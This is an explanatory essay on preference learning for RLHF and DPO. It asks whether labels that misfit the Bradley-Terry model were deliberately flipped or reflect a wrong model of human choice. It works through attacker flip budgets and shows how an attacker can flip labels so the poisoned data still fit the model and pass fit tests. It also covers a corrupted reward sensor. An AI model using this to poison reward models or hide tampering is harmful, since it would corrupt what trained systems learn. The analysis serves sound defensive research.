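# Telling deliberate corruption apart from a wrong model of human choice

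## How preferences are learned from choices, and what can go wrong

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from the choices they make. It uses preference labels, each of which records which of two options a person picked. One label carries very little information, so a learning system has to combine thousands of them, and to do that it needs an assumption about how people choose. When the labels don't fit the assumption, people may be choosing in ways it rules out, or someone may have tampered with the labels. These causes call for opposite remedies, but the dataset doesn't record which one is responsible.

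### From labels to a trained system

The best-known use of preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chat assistants. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Somebody has to write the function that assigns these rewards, and nobody knows how to write one for a task such as answering a question helpfully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that avoids this problem by alternating between two phases. First, people compare pairs of the system's outputs, and an algorithm uses their labels to fit a reward model, which is a function that gives each output a single score. Then the system trains against those scores as if they were the true reward. Two groups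 introduced the idea independently in 2011, and a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues became the usual reference for its modern form.

To train a language model on preferences, developers take a model already trained on text, sample two answers to the same prompt, and ask a labeller which is better. They fit the reward model to many such labels and then adjust the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and fits the language model to the labels directly. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan point out in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) that DPO keeps the same assumption about how labellers choose, so it does not avoid the problem of a wrong assumption. Training can also make an error worse, because a distorted reward favours the wrong behaviour and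 optimisation pushes the system further towards it. Ni and Lai raise this danger for noisy, biased and manipulated labels in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026).

### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. Each option x has a positive strength s(x), and a person picks x over y with probability equal to x's share of their summed strengths:

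P(x over y) = s(x) / (s(x) + s(y))

Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry model in 1928 to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023).

If three responses to one prompt, a, b and c, have strengths 4, 2 and 1, then a beats b with probability 4/(4 + 2), or 2/3. Similarly, b beats c with probability 2/3, and a beats c with probability 4/5. If labellers compare each pair 300 times, a is expected to beat b by 200 to 100, b to beat c by 200 to 100, and a to beat c by 240 to 60.

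The last of these results follows from the other two. The odds of a over b and of b over c are both 2 to 1, and under Bradley-Terry odds multiply along a chain, so the odds of a over c are exactly 4 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues show that this multiplication rule is enough to derive the whole model. The rule is a strong assumption, because although many people who prefer a to b and b to c will also prefer a to c, few will do so at exactly the rate implied by the other two pairs.

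In the clean example, the weaker response wins in 260 of the 900 expected labels, or 29 per cent, and none of those labels is a mistake. A label that puts c over a is therefore not suspicious on its own. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) reports that over 20 per cent of labels in some preference datasets are noisy, but a raw count of disagreements could not establish such a figure, because the model predicts many of them.

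Software usually works with scores, the logarithms of the strengths. With r(x) = ln s(x), the same formula becomes

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

The probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. In the example the scores are about 1.39, 0.69 and 0. A reward model replaces the list of scores with a neural network that computes a score from the text of a response. To fit it, an algorithm searches for the scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −ln P over the labels. At the true scores, a label ranking a over c adds 0.22 to that sum, and a label ranking c over a adds 1.61. The less probable label also has four times as strong an effect on the two scores during fitting. This is appropriate when the label is honest, but it also makes deliberately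 reversing labels an effective way to corrupt the model.

### Boltzmann rationality

Researchers who study people's actions in general, and not only their answers to paired questions, tend to start from Boltzmann rationality: a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it with a coefficient β for how rational the person is:

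P(x) = exp(β r(x)) / (the sum of exp(β r(y)) over every option y on offer)

At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. When only x and y are on offer, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β r(x)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(x) − r(y)))), which is the Bradley-Terry model with strengths exp(β r(x)). The running example uses β = 1 and values ln 4, ln 2 and 0. With the same values and β = 2, the strengths would be 16, 4 and 1, and the person would pick a over b four times in five.

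We cannot estimate β separately from the scale of the values using paired choices, because doubling one and halving the other leaves every choice probability unchanged. An erratic person with strong preferences can therefore have the same choice probabilities as a steady person with mild ones.

With all three responses available, the formula gives a, b and c probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The odds of a over b are still 2 to 1, as they were without c. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Anyone who uses the formula implicitly assumes that human choices have it, which is a substantial claim about people.

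Jeon and colleagues derive the rule as the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes the least, for a person whose choices come, on average, within a fixed distance of the best. This makes the rule a sensible default for an analyst who knows nothing else about the person, but it is not evidence that people choose this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls for richer models of bounded rationality on the grounds that inferring human values accurately requires them.

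### When the model is wrong

A model of choice is misspecified when no setting of its parameters can produce the true choice probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model: preferences are transitive, a single score determines them, only the difference in scores matters, and the annotator's identity has no effect. The guide adds that these assumptions often fail in practice.

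Suppose labellers honestly pick a over b two times in three and b over c two times in three, but split evenly between a and c. No three strengths in a Bradley-Terry model can produce those rates. The best-fitting model has a beating b 56 per cent of the time, b beating c 56 per cent and a beating c 61 per cent, so it is wrong on all three pairs. Collecting more labels would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

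Some violations of the Bradley-Terry model are harmless. The Thurstone-Mosteller model uses a normal curve instead of Bradley-Terry's logistic one, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually give very similar fits. Intransitive preferences are more serious, because no way of giving each option a single score can represent them. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) handles them with a general preference model, which drops the scores and uses the pairwise probabilities directly.

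A learner can also get people's preferences wrong because they chose in haste, even if nobody lied or made a slip. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes a person's deliberative reward, the evaluation they would reach after taking in everything relevant, from the odds of their actual choices, which reflect limited attention. A standard learner fits a Bradley-Terry model to those choices and treats the result as the person's considered values.

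### Three kinds of corruption

Corruption means that someone changed the labels or gave false ones, so that they don't record the choice the person would honestly make. The simplest case is a label flip, which reverses one label. Theorists work with three main versions of corruption, which differ in how freely the adversary can act.

Random flips are the mildest form of corruption. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that each label flips with the same small probability ε, below one half, regardless of its content. If a label would have favoured one option with probability p, it now favours that option with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). This moves the probability for every pair towards one half but never past it.

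The next type of bad data is what statisticians call Huber contamination. In the version that Zhou, Wu and colleagues use, each label comes from the honest source with probability 1 − α and from some other source with probability α. The other source may follow any rule, but Diakonikolas and Kane explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) that a Huber adversary does not see the honest data before acting.

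An adversary who sees the honest labels is far more dangerous than one who doesn't. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, let the adversary inspect the whole dataset and then set the labels of up to a fixed share of it, called the flip budget. Ni and Lai study a live variant, in which the adversary sees each honest label as it arrives and must decide then whether to use one of its limited flips.

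A 10 per cent corruption rate affects the running example very differently in the three cases. The table gives the expected wins out of 300 for the stronger response in each pair.

| Source of the labels | a over b | b over c | a over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest labellers only | 200 | 200 | 240 |
| Random flips | 190 | 190 | 222 |
| Bad source that always picks the weaker response | 180 | 180 | 216 |
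| Adversary who sees the labels and attacks one pair | 200 | 200 | 150 |

The adversary reverses 90 labels, all of them wins for a over c, which turns a four-to-one lead for a into a tie. One more flip would put c ahead and create a cycle, with a mostly chosen over b, b over c, and c over a. Random flips at the same rate don't change the ranking, but they do make the data depart from Bradley-Terry, under which the odds of a over c should equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. The odds for a over b and b over c each fall to about 1.73, which gives a product of 2.98, while the odds for a over c are 2.85. A small misfit can therefore come from accidental labeling errors alone.

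The names in this literature need some care. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, call their model Huber contamination, although their attacker inspects the data first and may alter the options as well as the labels. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, observes that the adversary who inspects the data also covers model misspecification, provided the true distribution is close enough to the assumed one. A guarantee against the worst adversary therefore also holds against an innocent mismatch of the same size. This is convenient for proving theorems, and it is one reason why researchers studying robust learning have had little need to ask whether the data were corrupted or the model was wrong.

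### Intent and effect

Three annotators could give the learner the same label, that c is better than a, for different reasons. One might have been tired and clicked the wrong button, another might have unusual values and sincerely prefer c, and the third might want to sabotage the system.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) list personal bias, ambiguous context, lack of training and malice as reasons for a wrong label, and they represent all of them the same way, by an offset added to the difference in scores. For a against c, the difference without an offset is 1.39. An offset of −2.77 changes it to −1.39 and lowers the chance that the label favours a from 4/5 to 1/5. The size of the offset measures the effect but doesn't show whether malice caused it.

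Whether a label is corrupt therefore does not depend on malice. The tired annotator's label is corrupt because it fails to record an honest choice. The label from the annotator with unusual values is sound, and any trouble it causes is the fault of a model that allows one score per response for everybody. Some published work classifies labels differently. Bukharin and colleagues test their method on simulated labellers who give extra weight to the latest part of what they watched, and they class the resulting labels as corrupted. By the definitions used here, the problem is misspecification, because a shortsighted person who reports a shortsighted preference has reported it correctly.

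### Why the cause matters

It makes sense to remove or discount corrupt labels, but if the model of human choice is wrong, the labels should stay and the model should change. Robust learning methods mostly remove or discount labels. Mandal and colleagues, for instance, keep only the share of the data that is most probable under the fitted model.

If that rule discards 90 labels from the last row of the table, where a and c stand at 150 each, all 90 will be labels that prefer c to a, because those are the least probable under the best Bradley-Terry fit. This leaves a ahead by 150 to 60. If an adversary created the tie, the rule has restored most of a's true lead, but if labellers were honestly divided, it has created a preference they do not have by deleting the choices that showed the model was wrong.

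Discarding data can bias the result even when the rule ignores how well each label fits. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, remove the pairs whose reversal could do the most harm, without trying to guess which ones an attacker changed. Their analysis includes a separate term for the bias this removal causes when every label is clean, and their upper limit on that bias rises in proportion to the share of pairs removed. A more flexible model carries the opposite risk, because one that can fit an even split between a and c will fit the adversary's 90 flips just as closely. The system will then treat those flips as something people want.

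## What the choices alone cannot reveal

Preference labels can show that the Bradley-Terry model does not describe them, but not whether the cause is deliberate corruption or a wrong model of human choice, because someone who flips the right labels can imitate any departure from the model. Simple arithmetic proves this and gives the smallest number of flips that would account for a particular misfit.

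### How many flips a misfit requires

Suppose clean labels for a pair of responses, x and y, favour x at a rate p, while the observed labels favour x at a lower rate q. An attacker can get from p to q by reversing a share p − q of all the pair's labels, choosing only labels that favour x. There are always enough of these, since p − q is never more than p. If q is higher than p, the attacker reverses labels that favour y instead. Either way, the smallest share that works is |p − q|, because each reversal changes the count for x by only one.

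In the clean 4:2:1 example, a beats c in 240 labels out of 300. If the data show 200, the gap is |4/5 − 2/3| = 2/15, and 2/15 of 300 labels is 40 flips. For a dataset with several pairs, the requirements add up:

flip budget needed = the sum, over all pairs, of (the pair's share of all labels) × |p − q|

An attacker with a budget of one half can produce any pattern of choice rates from a population that the Bradley-Terry model describes perfectly. If the clean population has no preferences, p is 1/2 for every pair, which the model represents with equal strengths. The difference |1/2 − q| then can't exceed 1/2 for any q.

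An attacker can lower the rate at which labels favour x from p to q by flipping at random, reversing each x-favouring label with probability (p − q)/p. Each label then favours x with probability p × (1 − (p − q)/p) = q, independently of the others, just as honest labels from a population with rate q would. The corrupted and honest datasets therefore have the same distribution as well as the same averages, and no statistic computed from the choices can separate them. The number of flips varies a little around the budget, but hitting a target count exactly could expose the attacker, because real labels scatter around their expected rates.

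|p − q| is the total variation distance between the two coins. Hopkins and Li (2024) explain in *Adversarially-Robust Inference on Trees via Belief Propagation* that a method that tolerates corruption also tolerates a slightly wrong model, because an adversary can pair samples from the assumed distribution with samples from the true one and alter only those that differ. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) gives a version for data already collected, in which altering up to a share ε of a sample is equivalent to moving its empirical distribution by at most ε.

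No test can reliably tell attacked data from honest data when both have the same distribution. If a test reports an attack with probability t on honest data, it also reports one with probability t on the attacked data. It therefore errs with probability t on honest data and 1 − t on attacked data, and the larger of these is at least one half. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* for anonymous labels whenever two explanations imply the same choice rates.

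Saravanan and colleagues were concerned with honest disagreement, which makes choices ambiguous even without an attacker. A lead of 200 to 100 for a over b could come from a population in which everyone picks a two times in three, or from one in which two thirds of people always pick a and the rest always pick b. By their analysis, it could also come from a population in which only a third of people prefer a, and the rest have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer.

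### A cycle and its rival explanations

Suppose labellers compare three responses, a, b and c, with 300 labels for each pair. In the data, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by 200 to 100. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and so predicts an even split for every pair, which matches none of the three results. At least six accounts of how people choose and what happened to their labels reproduce these rates exactly.

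| Source of the cycle | Labels flipped, of 900 | Truly best response |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal groups, with rankings abc, bca and cab | 0 | Differs by group |
| People who each prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and follow that preference two times in three | 0 | None |
| People with no preferences, and an attacker who flips 50 labels on each pair | 150 | All equal |
| Strengths 4:2:1 for a, b and c, and an attack on a versus c | 140 | a |
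| Strengths 4:2:1 for b, c and a, and an attack on a versus b | 140 | b |
| Strengths 4:2:1 for c, a and b, and an attack on b versus c | 140 | c |

In the three-group population, nobody has a cyclic preference. Two of the three groups rank a above b, two rank b above c, and two rank c above a, so the cycle appears only when the groups' labels are pooled. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses the same example for a single person whose ranking changes from one decision to the next.

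For the attack on a versus c, the clean rate for a is 4/5 and the observed rate is 1/3. The attacker must flip 4/5 − 1/3 = 7/15 of that pair's labels, which is 140 of 300, or 7/45 (15.6 per cent) of the whole dataset. The rates for the other two pairs are already 2/3 and need no changes. The cycle is symmetric in a, b and c, so renaming the responses gives the other two attacks, each with the same number of flips.

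No Bradley-Terry population can produce the cycle with fewer than 140 flipped labels. An analyst who looks for the smallest attack that explains the data will find three of this size, each implying a different favourite. If the analyst guesses that someone attacked a versus c and reverses 140 labels to repair the damage, a becomes the clear winner. But if the real attack was on a versus b, the true strengths are 4 for b, 2 for c and 1 for a, so the repair has promoted the worst response.

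The figure of 140 is for an attacker who can see the labels. A bad source that can't see them and always picks c would have to supply 175 of the 300 labels on a versus c, because some of its labels would replace ones that already favoured c. This illustrates Diakonikolas and Kane's general point that contamination measured by total variation distance is strictly stronger than Huber contamination.

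Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give another explanation, in which everyone has the same fixed ranking. Suppose a, b and c have values 3, 2 and 1, and random noise with an average of zero disturbs each comparison. Lopsided noise can still reverse a pair most of the time. If the noise added to a's 2-point advantage over c is −2.5 two times in three and +5 the rest of the time, it averages zero, yet c wins two comparisons out of three. If similar noise reverses each of the other pairs one time in three, the choices form a cycle in which a usually beats b, b usually beats c, and c usually beats a.

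Here the probabilities of choosing a over b, b over c and c over a sum to exactly 2, the maximum that the triangle inequality allows for any mixture of rankings. A sum above 2 would rule out the three groups as an explanation, but it would not establish that anyone has cyclic preferences. In another of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' examples, a person always ranks a above b above c but errs on 5 per cent of the a–b and b–c choices and on 25 per cent of the a–c choices, so the sum is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15. An attacker who flipped those shares of a perfectly consistent person's labels would produce identical numbers.

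Some researchers avoid the ambiguity by defining corruption as misfit to a model. *RoDiF* (2026), a method for training robots on human preferences, uses "corrupted preference labels" to mean inconsistencies that a single Bradley-Terry model fails to account for, such as label flips and annotator errors. The arithmetic above guarantees that some set of flips can explain any misfit, so the fact that this description fits a dataset is no evidence that anyone changed a label.

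### A perfect fit from corrupted labels

An attacker who roughly knows the clean rates can also choose flips that make the corrupted data fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. To erase the preferences of a clean 4:2:1 population, the attacker flips 50 labels (1/6) on a versus b, 50 (1/6) on b versus c and 90 (3/10) on a versus c, which is 19/90 (21.1 per cent) of all labels. Each pair is then split 150 to 150, as the model predicts for three equal strengths.

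Cheaper attacks can do more harm. The table gives the wins for the first-named response, out of 300.

| | a over b | b over c | a over c | Labels flipped, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 200 | 200 | 240 | 0 |
| Preferences erased | 150 | 150 | 150 | 190 |
| a and b tied for first | 150 | 220 | 220 | 90 |
| a and b exchanged | 100 | 240 | 200 | 180 |

All four rows satisfy the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In the third row the strengths are 2.75, 2.75 and 1, and a few more flips would make b the strongest. So an attacker with a budget of just over 10 per cent can replace the population's favourite while the data still fit the model exactly.

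Hiding the attack takes more flips. When every pair has the same number of labels, the fitted scores rank the responses by their total wins, which are 440 for a and 300 for b in the clean data. Flipping a label on a versus b takes one win from a and gives one to b, so 70 flips on that pair make the totals equal, but the result no longer fits the model. An attack that fits the model needs 90 flips, with 50 on a versus b and 40 on the comparisons with c, where the attacker has to weaken a and strengthen b to keep all three pairs consistent.

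A good fit is therefore evidence only against careless corruption. Someone who attacks one pair and ignores the rest will usually make that pair's odds inconsistent with those the other pairs imply. Tests of fit can detect this inconsistency, but they have no power against an attacker who has planned for them.

### Splitting choices into values and a way of choosing

An analyst who knew that nobody had altered the labels still could not read people's values directly from them. People make mistakes, and different combinations of values and mistakes can lead to the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) study this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which covers inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a person's reward function from what they do.

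Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which represents the person's values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed behaviour π when p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows π and the environment perfectly, so more observations can't help.

A planner is a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π is enough. Behaviour alone therefore places no restriction on values. An observer has to assume something about how people choose, and a wrong assumption will lead them to infer the wrong values.

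One reply is that planners like this one are absurd and that an observer should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They construct three absurd pairs of planner and values. In the first, the person values nothing and follows π by rote. In the second, the person values doing whatever π prescribes and does it. In the third, the person hates doing what π prescribes and always takes the action they hate most.

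All three absurd pairs are almost as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. In any compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward function produces the behaviour π, so even the shortest pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of π. Each absurd pair needs only that description and a few more instructions. This result assumes a programming language in which those instructions are short, as they are in ordinary languages but not in every conceivable one.

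Both parts of a sensible explanation can also be reversed without changing the choices it predicts. If people have values R and pursue them imperfectly, an observer can just as well say that they have values −R and pursue them imperfectly in reverse. This makes the program longer by little more than two minus signs. In the Boltzmann model, people with values ln 4, ln 2 and 0 for a, b and c and a rationality coefficient β of 1 choose each option with the same probability as people with values −ln 4, −ln 2 and 0 and a β of −1. The first group thinks a is best, while the second thinks c is best and tends to pick options it considers worse.

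Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, without proving it, that a sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible explanation would have to specify the size of every bias and explain why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree, across cultures and within them, about what counts as irrational. The conjecture is the weakest part of the paper, because human behaviour is itself very complex, and sensible values with a realistic planner might turn out to be the shortest way to generate it. A similar argument would also seem to undermine physics, where a "law" that lists every event fits all the observations. But even if the conjecture is false, the result about reversed values is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify what people want.

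Choosing the simplest explanation is no better a way to detect tampering, because "someone flipped 140 labels on one pair" and "there are three equal groups with different rankings" are both short descriptions of the 2/3 cycle.

Economists have reached similar conclusions about welfare. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin point out that any observed behaviour is consistent with any claim about which situations make people better off, because well-being may depend on the available options as well as the one chosen. They suggest adding a modest assumption that the choices could not have established, and seeing how much can then be learned from the choices.

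*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) gives the example of a person who has just seen a fair coin land heads six times in a row. She can bet on tails, for a 45 per cent chance of a dollar if tails comes up, or on heads, for a 55 per cent chance of a dollar if heads comes up. She bets on tails. If she values a dollar equally whichever way the coin lands, she must believe that tails is more likely, which is the gambler's fallacy. Suppose that after six heads she also chooses to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails she chooses the reverse. Each time she attaches blueberries to the outcome she wrongly thinks more likely, so she prefers blueberries. The assumption about money lets us infer both her mistake and her preference.

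Some errors in the assumed planner matter more than others. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) looks for necessary and sufficient conditions under which a wrong model of behaviour still gives usable rewards, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines this with an analysis of what behaviour leaves undetermined about the rewards. An analyst can use such results to judge how realistic a model needs to be, but they assume that the observed behaviour is genuine.

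### Learning from a corrupt reward signal

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what an agent can learn when its reward signal may be false. Each state has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. The robot can't tell whether standing in the shower has a high true reward or the sensor is broken.

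They measure performance by regret, the true reward that an agent misses compared with the best it could have obtained. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, then whatever the agent does, its worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible. The proof pairs each world with another in which a state's true reward is 1 − r instead of r, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the corruption function is changed so that the agent observes the same signal. Any course of action that does well in one world does equally badly in the other.

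Limiting the corruption does not always prevent high regret. Everitt and colleagues next assume that at most q states are corrupt, that some states may be known to be safe, and that the environment is easy to move around in and full of high rewards. They still find cases in which an agent's average regret approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. This happens even to an agent that treats the signal purely as evidence about the true reward, because it cannot tell from its observations which states are corrupt.

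Changing how the agent gets feedback solves the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it cannot check a faulty reading against any other observation. Everitt and colleagues consider "decoupled" feedback, in which the agent can also learn about a state from elsewhere, for example by asking a person in the kitchen about the shower. They prove that the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states, where at most q of those observations are false. In the second case, most of the observations must be correct, so the agent can rely on the majority.

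The smallest example has two states, at most one of them corrupt. If each state reports on both, and the reports agree that the reward is 0 in the first and 1 in the second, the agent can be certain of those rewards, because the reports could be wrong only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary agent, which receives each state's report only about itself, sees the same two rewards but can rule out only one of the four possible pairs of true rewards.

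For preference labels, separate companies supplying the labels could take the place of the different states. If an attacker controls at most one company, and two companies that recruit from the same population both report the 2/3 cycle, then honest labels contain that cycle. The agreement would not show that people chose well, since a bias common to all labellers would affect both companies. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that their assumptions suit faulty sensors, and that errors from an irrational human probably need different ones.

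They also describe a case that closely resembles the problem of interpreting labels. A system watches a person in a certain state and always sees them act as if to stay. The person may want to stay and succeed half the time. Or they may be trying to leave, also succeeding half the time, while the system misperceives their action. Both hypotheses predict the same observations. A system that assigns corruption the lower probability will infer that the person wants to stay, and if it is wrong, it will keep returning to the state the person was trying to escape.

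### What breaks the tie

A limit on the flip budget can rule out corruption as the whole explanation. Suppose access logs show that only one contractor, who supplied 90 of the 900 labels in the cycle, could have tampered with them. Every Bradley-Terry population is at least 140 flips from the cycle, so even if the contractor flipped all 90, the honest labels were at least 50 flips from fitting the model. These figures are approximate, because chance moves each pair's count by about eight labels, but they put a lower limit on how wrong the model must be. However, a budget large enough for an attack is not evidence that one happened.

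Assumptions about the form of the corruption can matter just as much. Random flips, for instance, never reverse which option in a pair is chosen more often, so they can't create a cycle from Bradley-Terry choices. If the corruption consists only of random flips, a cycle must come from the people's own choices. *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (2016) instead assumes that the labels come from two populations of annotators, one faithful and one adversarial.

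An analyst can instead restrict the assumptions about human choice. If honest labels certainly follow the Bradley-Terry model, the cycle must be due to corruption, although three possible attacks still require equally few flipped labels. Adding more responses can help distinguish between them. Suppose labellers also compare a fourth response, d, 300 times with each of the others. It loses to a by 240 to 60, loses to b by 200 to 100 and ties with c. If a is the true favourite, an attack that flips 140 labels in the comparison of a with c still explains all the results. Any other favourite now requires at least 190 flips. If the attacker could flip at most 180 of the 1,800 labels, or 10 per cent, a is the only possible favourite.

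*CURATRON* (2024) relies on this kind of redundancy in large sets of responses. It proves that an algorithm can identify corrupted comparisons if there are few enough of them and the clean choice probabilities follow a sufficiently regular pattern. The result depends on people's choices actually being that regular, because the algorithm would also mark an honest but irregular preference as corrupt.

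The remaining option is to collect data beyond the choices. Saravanan and colleagues show that asking the same annotators twice measures how much of the disagreement comes from differences between people. In the three-group population, nobody would contradict themselves, whereas people with cyclic preferences who follow them two times in three would contradict themselves on 4/9 of repeated questions. But we would expect the same 4/9 rate if everyone shared the 4:2:1 strengths and an attacker flipped labels on a versus c at random, so repeated questions alone can't distinguish cyclic preferences from that attack.

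Response times are another source of evidence, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use to distinguish cyclic preferences from noise. Trusted labels can also help. *CleanRM* (2026) proves that a small amount of clean feedback can be used to estimate how often each kind of label is wrong, under assumptions that include the two error rates summing to less than one. The most direct check is to collect new labels for the suspect pair, provided that whoever might have changed the old labels can't change the new ones.

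## Testing whether the assumed choice model fits

Each test of fit checks a condition that some class of honest populations satisfies. If the labels violate the condition by more than chance allows, either they were tampered with or they came from a population outside that class. The Bradley-Terry model defines a narrow class, so data can easily violate its condition, and a violation rules out few honest populations. Weaker conditions hold for more honest populations, so they are harder to violate, and a violation rules out more.

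### The loop condition

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of x over y equal r(x) − r(y). Adding them up around a triangle cancels every score:

ln odds(a over b) + ln odds(b over c) + ln odds(c over a) = 0

This restates the rule that odds multiply along a chain, so paired choices that satisfy it around loops of every length fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

In the 2/3 cycle, each of the three odds is 2 to 1, so the log-odds sum to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. The variance of a log-odds estimate from w wins and l losses is roughly 1/w + 1/l. With 30 labels per pair, each pair contributes 1/20 + 1/10 = 0.15, and the standard error of the sum is √0.45, or about 0.67. The sum is therefore 3.1 standard errors from zero, a gap that would occur by chance in about one in 500 datasets. With 300 labels per pair, it would be 9.8 standard errors from zero.

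The test's power depends heavily on which labels are flipped. With 300 labels per pair, randomly flipping 10 per cent of the labels in the clean 4:2:1 data gives a loop sum of only 0.05, or 0.2 standard errors. Reaching the usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors would take about 24,000 labels per pair. An attacker who reverses 80 of a's wins over c alters slightly fewer labels but produces a loop sum of 1.25, or 6 standard errors.

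Strictly, a rejection rules out only an untampered Bradley-Terry population. In practice it also counts against the Thurstone-Mosteller model, because the two models' predictions are so close. If a beats b in 200 of 300 comparisons and b beats c in 200 of 300, Bradley-Terry predicts that a will beat c in 240 of 300, and Thurstone-Mosteller predicts about 242.

A good fit can come from how the dataset was built. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley-Terry model holds whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt are drawn independently of each other. Suppose a developer draws the "preferred" response from a good generator, which produces a, b and c with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and independently draws the "rejected" one from a bad generator, which produces each equally often. The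 labels then exactly follow the Bradley-Terry model with strengths 4:2:1, even though nobody chose between the responses.

Pukdee and colleagues show that when the condition fails, standard training finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. Collecting extra labels for one pair can therefore change every score even if people's preferences stay the same.

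### Weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A also beats C at least half the time. It holds in any model that gives each option one score and makes the higher-scoring option the more likely choice. If a test rejects it, either the labels were tampered with or no such model describes the choices, however the model turns scores into probabilities.

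The 2/3 cycle breaks this condition, but by less than it breaks the loop condition. With 300 labels per pair, an attacker needs to flip only 51 labels to create the cycle's majorities from a population that satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, compared with 140 from a Bradley-Terry population. With 30 labels per pair, the evidence is also weaker, because moving one pair just past an even split would restore transitivity, and a lead of 20 to 10 is only 1.8 standard errors from an even split.

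A mixture of rankings can violate weak stochastic transitivity, as the three equal groups in the previous section do. For this reason, *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) recommends testing the triangle inequality instead. Any ranking of a, b and c agrees with one or two of the statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a". The probabilities of these three choices must therefore sum to between 1 and 2 in every mixture, which is what the triangle inequality requires.

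The table compares four datasets with 300 labels per pair.

| Labels | a over b | b over c | a over c | Loop sum | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 4:2:1 | 200 | 200 | 240 | 0 | Holds | 1.53 |
| 80 flips on a versus c | 200 | 200 | 160 | 1.25 | Holds | 1.80 |
| 2/3 cycle | 200 | 200 | 100 | 2.08 | Fails | 2.00 |
| Fixed ranking, errors of 5%, 5% and 25% | 285 | 285 | 225 | 4.79 | Holds | 2.15 |

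Bradley-Terry populations satisfy both weaker conditions, but the last two rows show that neither condition implies the other. The triangle inequality is stricter in the sense that three choice rates drawn uniformly at random satisfy it two-thirds of the time, while they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity three-quarters of the time.

The last row is Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' example from the previous section. A ranking that puts c above a must reverse at least one of the other two pairs. Labels reverse each of those pairs only 5 per cent of the time, so a mixture of rankings could put c above a at most 10 per cent of the time, but the observed rate is 25 per cent. With 300 labels per pair, the sum of 2.15 is 4.9 standard errors above the limit, but with 30 it is only 1.5. Firmly rejecting the limit would rule out every error-free mixture of rankings.

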